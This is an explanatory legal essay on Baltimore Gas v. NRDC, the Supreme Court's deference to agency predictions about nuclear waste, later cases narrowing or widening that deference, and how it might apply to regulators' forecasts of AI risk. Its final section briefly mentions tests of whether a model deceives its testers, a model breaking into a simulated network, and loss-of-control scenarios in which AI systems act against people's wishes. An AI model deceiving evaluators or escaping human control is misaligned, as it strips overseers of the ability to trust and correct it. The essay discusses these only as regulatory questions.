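# Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC (1983) and Judicial Deference to Agency Predictions about AI Risk

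## What the Supreme Court decided about nuclear waste

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), or *Baltimore Gas*, the US Supreme Court considered how closely judges should check the scientific predictions of government agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged that assumption and lost 8–0. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science "must generally be at its most deferential," and lawyers have cited the line ever since. Officials who regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or who decide not to, also have to predict harms that nobody has yet been able to measure, so the case bears on how far courts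 would second-guess them. The case does not favor caution, since the agency that won had set a risk aside.

### The two statutes

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets out how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. A court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law." Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges decide whether the agency considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts it found to its choice, not whether the choice was right. They base this review on the administrative record, which is the evidence and reasoning the agency had before it when it decided.

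The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires an agency to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of any major action, including licensing a reactor. The agency must consider every significant effect and show the public that it has done so. After taking this "hard look", it may still go ahead, because NEPA does not require it to put the environment above its other concerns.

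### Table S-3

A utility needed one license to build a reactor and another to run it. At the construction stage, a three-member licensing board held a public hearing and weighed the plant's benefits against its costs and environmental impact. Much of a reactor's environmental impact occurs elsewhere, at uranium mills, enrichment plants and wherever the spent fuel ends up, and it is about the same for every reactor of a given size. The Commission therefore calculated that impact once, in Table S-3. The table listed the resources used and the pollution released in supplying and disposing of one year's fuel for a model 1,000-megawatt reactor. Its entries included 100 acres of land temporarily committed, about 11.4 billion gallons of water, and 400,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive krypton gas. Each plant's environmental statement included the table, and the boards could not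 reconsider its numbers.

The dispute was over one line of the table, which covered high-level waste and transuranic waste (made of elements heavier than uranium). These wastes stay toxic for at least 250,000 years, according to *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), the D.C. Circuit ruling that the Supreme Court reversed. The final table listed 11 million curies of this waste per reactor per year, by far its largest radioactive entry, next to the words "Buried at Federal Repository." No such repository existed. The Commission assumed that one would, and that nothing would escape after workers sealed it (the zero-release assumption).

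The Commission issued the table three times, with similar numbers but more openness each time about the doubts behind them. The 1974 version gave no figure for the buried waste because the staff believed that engineers would develop a way to isolate it. That belief rested on the testimony of a single Commission employee (Elliott, 2021, *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*). When the Commission proposed the 1977 interim version, it admitted that the risk of repository failure was uncertain but expected research to settle most of the open questions within a few years. In the interim table, it stated that the waste would stay buried and have no effect.

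In the final 1979 rule, the Commission conceded that water might enter a repository, dissolve the waste and carry it back to the surface, but it kept the zero-release assumption. It judged the evidence "tentative but favorable" that a suitable site would be found in bedded salt, and it considered and rejected including the uncertainty in the table. It also barred licensing boards from weighing the uncertainty case by case, because the question was the same for every reactor and it saw no advantage in having boards answer it repeatedly.

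### The litigation, 1971 to 1983

NRDC first raised the waste problem in April 1971, when the Vermont Yankee plant applied for its operating license. The licensing board refused to hear evidence on it. An appeal board agreed in 1972. It called the effects speculative and remote and said they belonged in later proceedings on waste facilities. NRDC answered that by then the country would already have committed itself to producing the waste. The Commission responded to the dispute by writing Table S-3.

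On July 21, 1976, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the waste portion of the 1974 rule because it found the Commission's procedures inadequate. Judge Tamm thought the procedures were fine but the record too thin to support zero release. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), holding that courts generally cannot demand more procedure from an agency than the statutes do. A comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, *Vermont Yankee* (1978), highlighted the justices' blunt phrase "judicial intervention run riot." The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the record supported the rule.

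The D.C. Circuit ruled on April 27, 1982, with all three versions of the table and a much larger record before it. Judge David Bazelon, writing for a divided panel, considered two readings of the zero-release assumption and rejected both. He found that it was a clear error if read as a finding of fact. He wrote that an agency may enter a zero only if there is no significant risk, and that finding harm unlikely is not enough, because any agency could then escape its duty to disclose uncertainty by predicting that the harm would not happen. He pointed to a federal interagency group that had told the President in 1979 that zero release "cannot be assured."

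Bazelon thought it more likely that the assumption divided the work, so that the Commission would consider the waste and the licensing boards would not have to. He did not object to settling the matter once for all reactors. But the Commission had considered the risk in isolation and then dropped it, without finding that it was insignificant or outweighed by some common benefit, so the risk could never influence a licensing decision. Bazelon did accept the table's figures for radioactive gases, because the Commission had used worst-case estimates for them, and a board that weighs the upper bound of a harm has fully accounted for the risk.

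Judge Malcolm Wilkey wrote a 65-page dissent. Lawyers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission summarized his objection as being that the court had impermissibly substituted its judgment for the agency's on what was essentially a policy decision. Wilkey thought the Commission had disclosed the uncertainties and taken its hard look. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) reports that he accused the court of casting itself as "high public protector of all that is good."

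Oral argument in *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, on April 19, 1983, narrowed the dispute considerably. David Strauss, for the government, agreed that a plant's opponents could use the table's gas figures in arguments to a licensing board, but they could not argue that buried waste might leak. Timothy Atkeson, for NRDC, conceded to Justice O'Connor that the Commission had on the whole considered the relevant evidence and had identified all the major areas of uncertainty. He objected that no licensing board could act on those uncertainties, even for a marginal plant where the waste risk might change the decision.

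Nobody seriously challenged the finding that storage would probably be safe, but nobody called the uncertainties trivial or denied that the effects would be significant if the assumption proved badly wrong. The justices had to decide whether the Commission could rule, once for all reactors, that the uncertainty was too small to change any licensing decision, and so stop the licensing boards from weighing it.

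### Why the Commission won

The Court ruled unanimously on June 6, 1983, with Justice Lewis Powell not participating. Writing for the eight justices, O'Connor agreed with Bazelon that an agency must factor significant environmental risks into its decisions. She held that the Commission had done so when it made the general rule, and that NEPA does not dictate how an agency organizes its internal decisionmaking. The zero-release assumption would be unlawful only if the Commission had been arbitrary in judging that the uncertainty could not affect any individual license. She gave three reasons for concluding that it had not been.

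The Court upheld the Commission's assumption partly because it had a limited purpose. The Commission was not choosing a disposal technology or site when it wrote Table S-3. Other proceedings were addressing those questions, including a "waste confidence" inquiry into whether safe disposal was likely at all, and Congress had just passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set a schedule for finding sites. Strauss had told the Court that the Commission would halt all reactor licensing if it ever lost reasonable assurance of safe disposal.

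O'Connor also stressed that the zero was one figure in a table that deliberately overstated other harms. The Commission had assumed that the fuel canisters would corrode before the repository closed and that all the volatile material in the fuel would escape. It had also overestimated the fuel a reactor burns and underestimated the electricity it produces. She reasoned that overestimating releases before the repository was sealed could balance underestimating them afterward. This offset is weaker than she suggested. The Commission counted roughly 420,000 curies of escaping gas, nearly all krypton, against 11 million curies in the ground. Curies measure radioactivity, not harm, but a surplus of that size could offset only a small leak. The case for expecting a small leak depended on the staff's estimates about the repository.

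Justice O'Connor's remaining reason is two sentences and a citation. She wrote that the Commission was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science," and that a court should generally be at its most deferential when reviewing that kind of determination, as opposed to simple findings of fact. She cited a plurality opinion and a dissent from a 1980 workplace-safety case but did not explain how this extra deference would differ from ordinary deference.

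Later courts often quoted those two sentences without the rest, but the opinion relies much more on the table's narrow purpose and its built-in pessimism. When O'Connor summed up her holding, she did not mention the frontiers of science. She described the assumption as "a policy judgment concerning one line in a conservative Table," made for the limited purpose of individual licensing. She also found it significant that two commissioners who disliked the assumption had still accepted it. Commissioner Bradford considered the zero a responsible working assumption that did not seem to undermine the table's overall conservatism. Commissioner Gilinsky, who was harsher, wanted the Commission to decide openly whether to license any reactors at all, and not hide a yes behind a table of numbers. Yet he thought it "naive" to suppose that fuel-cycle releases could decide the outcome for some plants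 and not for others.

The best argument for the rule is Gilinsky's point that if every reactor adds the same waste to the same repository, the waste seems to be a reason to license all of them or none. But a risk that is the same for every plant could still justify rejecting one whose benefits only just outweigh its other drawbacks, like Atkeson's marginal plant. The D.C. Circuit had noted that the Commission itself recognized the uncertainties as relevant where the balance was close. To uphold the rule, the Court had to accept the Commission's view that the risk was too small to matter even in those cases, and it did so partly by deferring to the Commission on the science.

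The Commission had gathered more than 1,100 pages of prepared direct testimony and 1,200 pages of oral hearings. O'Connor called the volume impressive but gave far more weight to the statement published with the final rule, which described how water might enter a salt repository through faulting, a meteor strike or human intrusion. The staff estimated that a meteor big enough to damage a repository would hit a given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years, and that faulting through the Delaware Basin in New Mexico, if the repository were there, would occur once in 25 billion years. Over 250,000 years, at a constant rate, that is about one chance in 200 million for the meteor and one in 100,000 for the fault. The staff also modeled contaminated water flowing out of a failed repository and found the consequences insignificant. They conceded that nobody could rigorously verify risks over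 such a long period.

McChesney, writing two months after the decision, found it troubling that an agency could address such large uncertainties only in summary, but thought it hard to fault the Court under NEPA as it stood. The ruling also immediately removed legal doubt about some 90 reactor licenses and permits issued since 1974.

### What became of the repository

As of late 2026 the United States has no permanent repository for this waste. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*, Congress limited the search in 1987 to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which is mostly tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash. The Commission's analysis had instead assumed bedded salt. The Obama administration suspended the project and Congress later declined to fund its revival, but Yucca Mountain remains the only authorized candidate site (Congressional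 Research Service, 2026). The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes a federal waste-disposal program that consists largely of managing the waste fund and the disposal contracts, paying for legal work and guarding the mountain.

The department resumed its search in January 2026, after 16 years, by inviting states to host nuclear projects that could include waste disposal, according to *After 16 years, DOE resumes search for nuclear waste solution* (Camacho, 2026). It has since signed memoranda of understanding with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho. More than 95,000 metric tons of waste have accumulated, according to *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026), updated on November 12, lists 80 storage sites and attributes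 the Yucca Mountain delay to political and legal opposition. Because of that delay, the government had paid utilities and other reactor owners $12.2 billion in settlements and judgments by September 2025.

So far the failure has been in picking a site and building on it, which the country was expected to do, rather than in containment. No American repository has taken in spent fuel from commercial reactors, so the staff's estimates for meteors, faults and groundwater remain untested there. In 1982 Bazelon had listed the risk of having no repository separately, as the chance that waste would have to stay somewhere else, possibly at the reactors. Three years before that, the interagency group had warned that the institutional problems might prove harder than the technical ones.

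## How later courts widened and limited the rule

Frontier-science deference is the extra deference that courts, citing *Baltimore Gas*, give to an agency's predictions on unsettled science within its expertise. The APA does not mention it, and it grew out of what Elliott calls a "casual statement" in O'Connor's opinion. Because she never defined its limits, other judges have had to do so case by case. An agency can lose the deference if it omits its reasons, slants its forecast or presents a legal question as a technical one. In 2025 the Supreme Court used a railway case to extend O'Connor's 1983 statement well beyond frontier science.

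### Where the phrase came from

The 1980 case that O'Connor cited, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, is usually called the *Benzene* case. It took the phrase from *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson*, a 1974 D.C. Circuit decision on limits for asbestos dust in workplaces, which ELR's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Hodgson* (1974) summarizes. Unions had sued because they thought the strictest limit would take effect too late. The court said some of the questions were "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge." Nobody yet had the data for a fully informed factual finding on them, so decisions had to rest more on policy judgment and less on "purely factual analyses."

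The judges thought that nobody, including the officials, knew the answer, so it made no sense to demand factual proof. But they still required the Secretary of Labor to say where the facts ran out and explain what had persuaded him. Under this approach, they upheld most of the asbestos standard.

Two years later, makers of lead additives for gasoline challenged federal limits on lead, this time as too strict. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit quoted the *Hodgson* passage and upheld the limits, reasoning that regulation under a precautionary statute should come before the harm. Congress had passed several such laws in the early 1970s. In *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law*, Davis calls them "basic science-forcing" because they let agencies regulate on findings at the edge of what scientists knew.

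In *Benzene*, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 without working out how much harm 10 parts did. As a policy, it presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe and set the limit as low as industry could manage. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, agreed that judges owed the agency "some leeway" at the frontiers of scientific knowledge. The agency could use cautious assumptions, "risking error on the side of overprotection," if reputable scientific thought supported them.

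OSHA still lost. Stevens read the statute to require a finding that existing exposures posed a significant risk, which the agency had not made. He did not require the finding to be precise. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, he wrote, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, thought the plurality was demanding numbers that scientists could not supply.

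O'Connor cited both opinions three years later in *Baltimore Gas*, but the plurality fits that case awkwardly. Stevens had given leeway to a regulator that might overstate a danger, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had counted a danger as zero. *Benzene* supports letting an agency decide before the science is settled, but not letting it err toward less protection. To justify the zero, O'Connor had to rely on the pessimistic assumptions in the rest of Table S-3.

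### Predictions and plain facts

Many scientific questions in court are neither frontier predictions nor the "simple findings of fact" that O'Connor contrasted with them. For example, nobody can directly determine whether a past exposure caused a particular illness. The Fifth Circuit faced that question in *Hayward v. United States Department of Labor* (2008). Milton Hayward had worked in the nuclear weapons program for more than 15 years and died of an extremely rare prostate cancer. His widow could collect $150,000 only if radiation at work was at least as likely as not to have caused it. The department's software, which draws on cancer rates among Japanese atomic bomb survivors, calculated a probability of 21.41 percent.

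Margaret Hayward argued that the software's standard settings did not suit a cancer this rare, and she asked the department to use a feature that allows for additional uncertainty. A department physicist consulted the software's developer and advised against using it. The department explained that its prostate cancer data already covered rare types, and that her medical studies dealt with patients treated with radiation, which is far more concentrated than exposure at work. The judges upheld the denial, writing that they were not chemists, biologists or statisticians and that their job was to hold agencies to "certain minimal standards of rationality."

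The Fifth Circuit never cited *Baltimore Gas*, but it gave much the same deference to a finding about one man's past, relying on ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review and one of its own earlier decisions. Its deference seems to have depended on the use of a technical model rather than on any prediction. The D.C. Circuit likewise gives an "extreme degree of deference" to agencies' statistics and modeling, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025).

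*Hayward* also shows that scarce data can hurt the person challenging an agency's figure. Doctors had reported fewer than 50 cases of this cancer in English, and the judges asked in a footnote what valid study could ever justify changing the settings. The shortage of evidence made the department's figure less certain but left the widow with almost nothing to dispute it with.

### Missing reasons

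Eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court ruled against another agency that had discounted a danger despite uncertainty. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), federal highway safety officials had rescinded a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. They reasoned that carmakers would nearly always choose detachable automatic belts, and that they could no longer predict a substantial rise in belt use.

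The justices unanimously found the rescission arbitrary because the officials had not considered simply requiring airbags. Five of them also thought the officials had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly, but O'Connor dissented on that point. Justice Byron White wrote for the Court that an agency may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty' as a justification for its actions." He applied the same test to repealing a safety rule as to making one.

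*State Farm* became the standard account of arbitrary-and-capricious review. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program summarizes the test as whether an agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem" or gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. The two 1983 decisions are compatible under this test because courts defer to judgments that an agency has made and explained. The Commission had listed the ways a repository might fail and estimated the consequences, while the highway officials had made no judgment about airbags and given no reasons for rejecting an airbag requirement.

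A court applied this limit to the Commission itself in 2012. The Commission had repeatedly revised its predictions in the separate "waste confidence" inquiry, which had partly reassured O'Connor. In 1984 it predicted a repository by 2007–2009, and in 1990 it moved the date to 2025. In 2010, after the Yucca Mountain project was abandoned, it dropped the date and predicted a repository "when necessary." It also extended the period for which it considered spent fuel safe at a reactor site from 30 to 60 years after the plant's license expired.

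Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups sued. Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel that the Commission had left out three things:

- It had not examined what would happen if no repository ever opened. It pointed to Table S-3, but the table presumes a repository and so cannot show the effects of not having one.
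- It had inferred that leaks from the cooling pools would be harmless because past leaks had been. Those might have been harmless because of local conditions or "even sheer luck," and thirty more years of storage called for a look forward.
- It had estimated how likely a fire in a cooling pool was, but not how much damage one would do.

Sentelle held that an agency must weigh the probability of a harm together with its consequences. If the agency concludes that the combined risk is insignificant, a court would give that conclusion considerable deference. But an agency can skip analyzing the consequences only if the harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero. A "reasonable assurance" that a repository would open did not show that the probability of failure was that low.

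He cited *Baltimore Gas* for the Commission's right to settle common questions once for all plants, and did not try to distinguish it on its facts. He accepted that the Commission's technical expertise called for the "most deferential" treatment, but held that the Commission had "failed to conduct a thorough enough analysis here to merit our deference." This comes close to what Bazelon had demanded in 1982, but the staff in 1979 had modeled a failed repository, and in 2010 there was no comparable analysis for a court to defer to.

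In August 2012, the Commission responded to the ruling by suspending final decisions on new reactor licenses and renewals that depended on the rejected findings, according to the National Law Review's *Nuclear Regulator Announces Temporary Suspension of Licensing Decisions* (2012). It then wrote a full environmental impact statement on storing the spent fuel for a long time, possibly forever, and issued a new rule in 2014. The states and environmental groups sued again and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), an opinion Sentelle also wrote.

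The court upheld the new analysis mainly because it filled the gaps in the earlier one. The Commission now described the effects of never opening a repository and discussed the probability of that without estimating a number, since nobody had shown how to calculate one. It also examined the consequences of leaks and fires. It conceded that a breakdown of the institutions guarding the fuel would be "catastrophic" but judged the probability remote, and the court accepted its assumption that those institutions would last indefinitely. Sentelle wrote that predictive judgments deserve deference even when they rest on incomplete data.

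The 2016 decision was also more lenient than *Baltimore Gas* in one respect. O'Connor had relied on the fact that the Commission had overstated other harms. This time the states pointed out that the Commission had not used worst-case figures. Its earthquake data covered about 70 percent of reactor sites, and it admitted that an accident could do more harm at sites with larger nearby populations than those it had studied. The court agreed that the estimates did not set an upper limit on the harm, but held that they did not have to, because a "thorough and comprehensive" study of risks common to all plants was enough.

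### Slanted forecasts

Courts also expect a forecast to be an honest attempt at accuracy. Each year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to project how much cellulosic biofuel, made from the woody parts of plants, the industry would produce, and it based refiners' obligations on that projection. For 2012 the EPA favored a high figure to encourage the industry. The D.C. Circuit rejected the projection in 2013 because the method "did not take neutral aim at accuracy." In 2023 the same court ruled against a federal fisheries agency that had used worst-case assumptions to protect right whales, because the law called for an empirical judgment about what was "likely."

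These rulings narrow the leeway that Stevens described in *Benzene*. OSHA could lean toward protection because its statute required it to protect workers based on the best available evidence. An agency whose statute requires the most accurate estimate may not lean either way, even if its motives are good and the science is uncertain.

### Science and law

In *Benzene*, the justices had already given OSHA leeway on how dangerous benzene was while deciding for themselves whether the statute required a finding of significant risk. Later courts often failed to keep these two questions separate. The distinction became less clear in 1984, when *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. For the next forty years, an agency could expect deference on both questions.

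*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats, and the Court overruled *Chevron* in deciding their case. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the APA leaves questions of law to judges and sets no deferential standard for answering them. He considered the omission significant because the same section "does mandate that judicial review of agency policymaking and factfinding be deferential." *Loper Bright* left *Baltimore Gas* standing because O'Connor had deferred to the agency's scientific and policy judgment, not its interpretation of NEPA. Roberts also recognized that Congress can give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate." Courts then decide how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it reasonably.

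The change gives agencies more reason to describe their decisions as technical. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes this incentive and points to the EPA's 2025 proposal to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which combined scientific claims with policy arguments and new readings of the Clean Air Act. Only the scientific claims could receive heightened deference, so a court would have to separate them from the rest before reviewing such a decision.

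### The railway case

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry waxy crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved it in 2021, after preparing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval in 2023, largely because the Board had not adequately examined the effects of the extra drilling in Utah and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that the appeals court reasoned that the Board could have prevented those effects by refusing to approve the railway.

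The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 on May 29, 2025, with Justice Neil Gorsuch not participating. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who as an appeals judge had joined the 2016 nuclear waste decision, wrote for five justices. He held that the lower court had not deferred enough and that NEPA did not require the Board to study projects separate from the railway. Courts "should not micromanage" agencies' choices about how far to look and how much detail to give if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness," according to the Supreme Court's official summary. Kavanaugh added that a flawed statement does not necessarily require a court to overturn a project's approval, unless there is reason to think that the agency might have refused approval after a better one.

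Kavanaugh cited *Baltimore Gas* as "black-letter administrative law." He wrote that a reviewing court "must be at its 'most deferential'" when an agency speculates, predicts or judges scientific matters, and settles questions such as whether an effect is significant or an option is feasible. His version omits O'Connor's "generally" and her references to the agency's special expertise and the frontiers of science. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* already quotes his words and credits them to the 1983 opinion.

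The same commentary argues that the majority "goes beyond precedent" by extending heightened deference to nearly every decision an agency makes under NEPA, including many that mix law with fact. This is largely right. The Board left out drilling and refining because of the limits of its own authority, not because the science was difficult. The result in *Baltimore Gas* gives Kavanaugh some support, because O'Connor upheld a judgment that the uncertainty was not significant enough to affect any license. But she gave three reasons for upholding it, and he adopted only one of them, deference to the agency.

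Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without the extra deference. She would first ask whether the agency's statute lets it reject a project because of the harm in question, and only then whether the agency reasonably treated that harm as too remote to study. She decided the case on the first question because the Board had no power to turn down a railway over what its trains would carry. She wrote that the outcome "follows inexorably from our precedent," according to the law firm Fredrikson.

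Lawyers disagree about how much *Seven County* changed. Schiff and Yates argue in their paper *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the decision ended the modern era of environmental law, at least for NEPA. The result was no surprise, since environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases the Supreme Court has decided, according to *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*. The ruling is narrow, according to the Columbia Law School commentary, partly because Kavanaugh said the question was "not close." But lower courts will find it hard to disregard the passages on deference, because his first ground for reversing was that the court below had not deferred to the agency.

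It is less clear whether those passages apply outside NEPA. The phrase "black-letter administrative law" suggests that they do. But Kavanaugh tied his "substantial deference" to NEPA's requiring only a report, and the Columbia commentary concludes that ordinary APA review should still govern when an agency may have breached a statute that limits what it can do.

Early lower-court decisions have mostly favored the agencies. A week after *Seven County*, according to Kranz and Perls, Judge Karen Henderson of the D.C. Circuit wrote separately in a pipeline case to criticize how far courts had expanded NEPA. Duncan and Menard's *D.C. Circuit Recognizes Seven County's Abrogation of Sabal Trail* reported that later in 2025 her court acknowledged that *Seven County* had overridden *Sabal Trail*, the court's own 2017 decision on greenhouse gases from burning the gas that a pipeline delivers.

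An agency can still lose in court if it doesn't explain its decision. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the environmental review for Willow, a large oil project in Alaska, but faulted the Bureau of Land Management for not explaining why it departed from a standard it had used to rule out other options. The court sent the decision back to the agency but left the approval in force. Kranz and Perls point out that *Seven County* did not overrule the cases requiring a "hard look."

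The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* describes *Seven County* and *Loper Bright* as complementary, leaving statutes to judges and technical judgments to agencies. Bolinder (2026), who favors extreme deference on whether a decision was reasonable, agrees that interpreting the statute and reviewing the agency's judgment are separate steps but finds that some courts have merged them. Bolinder warns that a judge who does so will "smuggle deference into legal review" and bring back *Chevron* under another name.

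## Whether the reasoning carries over to predictions about AI

Writers who connect *Baltimore Gas* with AI have mostly written about agencies' use of AI. Elliott worried that courts would approve decisions simply because a computer had made them, and gave *Hayward*, the radiation compensation case, as an example. He called the Labor Department's cancer software an early use of artificial intelligence, though that is a loose description of a program based on cancer rates among atomic bomb survivors.

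*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, imagines the Food and Drug Administration tightening its rules for certain drugs because a machine-learning model predicts that the drugs will harm children, though nobody at the agency can explain the prediction. Some scholars would extend frontier-science deference to such a rule because machine learning is a frontier technology. The note replies that even a carefully designed and tested model can make bad predictions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites *Baltimore Gas* as an example of deference under uncertainty and proposes "deference to audit", which would reward agencies for checking their AI tools against set standards.

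In these discussions, the agency uses AI to predict something else, such as a drug's side effects. An agency's prediction about whether AI itself will cause a disaster raises different questions. Few published arguments appear to apply *Baltimore Gas* to such predictions, so the analysis below extends the doctrine and does not describe settled law.

The argument for deference would run as follows:

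1. The agency is making a prediction, not reporting a simple fact.
2. The prediction falls within its special expertise.
3. The science is unsettled.
4. A court would judge the matter worse than the agency.
5. The agency disclosed the uncertainty and weighed it.

So a court should accept the agency's prediction, even if the judges would have made a different one. In her two sentences on deference, O'Connor assumes without saying so that judges would make worse predictions than the agency.

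### Measurements and forecasts

Some of an agency's statements about AI would report measurements. For example, a testing laboratory might report that a new model broke into a simulated company network on every attempt, with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network. If an agency quoted the success rate but didn't mention that the network was undefended, a court could catch the omission without knowing much about AI, and frontier-science deference would not excuse it. The agency would be making a prediction if it said what the same model would do to a hospital whose staff are watching for intruders.

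An agency that wanted to play down the danger could also cite a measurement. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. But the trial tested mid-2025 models, so an agency that relied on it to call late-2026 models harmless would be making a forecast. It would also be treating a failure to detect an effect as proof that there was none.

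Forecasts of loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them, are much further from measurement. There are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to calculate a frequency. Tests can show whether a model deceives its testers, but the forecast also depends on what developers, governments and other AI systems would do next. The forecast is plainly a prediction, but only partly a scientific one. Elliott argues much the same about *Baltimore Gas* itself. In his view, scientists already understood the health risks of radiation, and whether the country could build something that would isolate waste for thousands of years was a question of engineering "and perhaps philosophy".

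*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a model's capabilities generally can't be measured until after training, and that risk is harder to measure than capability. A license to train a model would therefore rest almost entirely on prediction, while a license to release one could rest partly on tests.

### How much of the expertise is the agency's own

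The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed reactors for years and employed people who could model a leaking repository. A US agency that judged frontier models would depend much more on developers for information and access. Developers know how much computing power they used and what data they trained on, and outsiders usually need their cooperation to test a model with its safeguards off. Lawmakers have tended to accept this dependence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report on their most powerful models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, "as reasonably assessed by the developer."

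A US agency could cite tests by another government's experts, but those tests would show the other government's expertise. Using AI in its own offices does not make the US government an expert on AI catastrophes either. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI while the government was cutting its expert workforce.

Elliott objects to presuming that people are experts because they work for the government. He wants courts to examine the qualifications of those who made the technical judgment and, if the agency claims deference on scientific grounds, to ask whether its own scientists agreed. When he was general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency from 1989 to 1991, the lawyer who wrote the official reasons was almost never in the room when the administrator made the final decision.

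Even expert agencies can fail if outsiders cannot check their work. Yellin's *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* (1983) describes the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear program before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission existed, as having scientific and engineering skills "of the highest order." But committed insiders dominated its decisions, and later investigations found that it had neglected quality control and the training of reactor staff.

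Regulators often rely on company data, so an agency would not lose judicial deference merely because it depended on developers for data. The agency would need the power to demand information, staff who could rerun the important tests, and a record of what they checked. If it simply adopted a developer's safety report, the court would have no expert agency judgment to defer to.

### When the evidence does not decide the question

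Elliott thinks O'Connor's rule is "backwards." He argues that an agency's decision depends more on policy when the science is less settled, so courts should ask harder questions in those cases. They should also make the agency write down its scientific assumptions, because new research is more likely to overturn them in those cases. Emily Meazell, a law professor he quotes, expected agencies to respond to "super deference" by stressing the science and obscuring "the policy decisions filling the scientific gaps." Yellin had already argued in 1983, based on the nuclear waste litigation, that special deference does not encourage reasoned decisions.

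The objection applies strongly to AI. Tests might eventually narrow estimates of a disaster's probability, but they could not show whether a 1 percent risk of disaster is worth taking.

Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, takes nearly the opposite view. He considers uncertainty so deep that nobody can justify assigning probabilities to the outcomes. An agency may then have a good reason to make a decision but no good reason to choose one option over another.

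Vermeule's example is the flat-tailed horned lizard. The Interior Department had to decide whether the species was threatened, but its method of estimating the population from droppings had been discredited, and a newer method had not yet produced reliable numbers. The department found that the lizards were persisting, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the finding for lack of evidence. Vermeule points out that the opposite finding would have failed for the same reason. He sides with Judge John Noonan, who wrote in dissent that "in a guessing contest one might defer to the government umpire."

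Vermeule applies this reasoning to how cautious an agency should be. In the standard model he uses, the decision maker gives the worst case a weight α, between 0 and 1, and the best case the remaining weight:

value of an option = α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome)

The value of α runs from 0, complete optimism, to 1, complete pessimism. No particular value in between is rationally required, so Vermeule would let the agency choose one without explaining why. He praises *Baltimore Gas* for allowing an optimistic choice. But O'Connor relied heavily on the pessimistic assumptions in the rest of the table, which Vermeule mentions only in a footnote.

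Elliott and Vermeule agree that courts may check whether an agency gathered enough information, but they disagree about whether the agency must then justify its degree of caution. On AI, Vermeule has a reasonable case that such a justification may not exist. He treats intractable disagreement among experts as one sign that an agency has no further reasons to give, and experts disagree in this way about forecasts of AI catastrophe. Cautious assumptions can also support either allowing or refusing a technology, since refusing it may carry catastrophic risks too.

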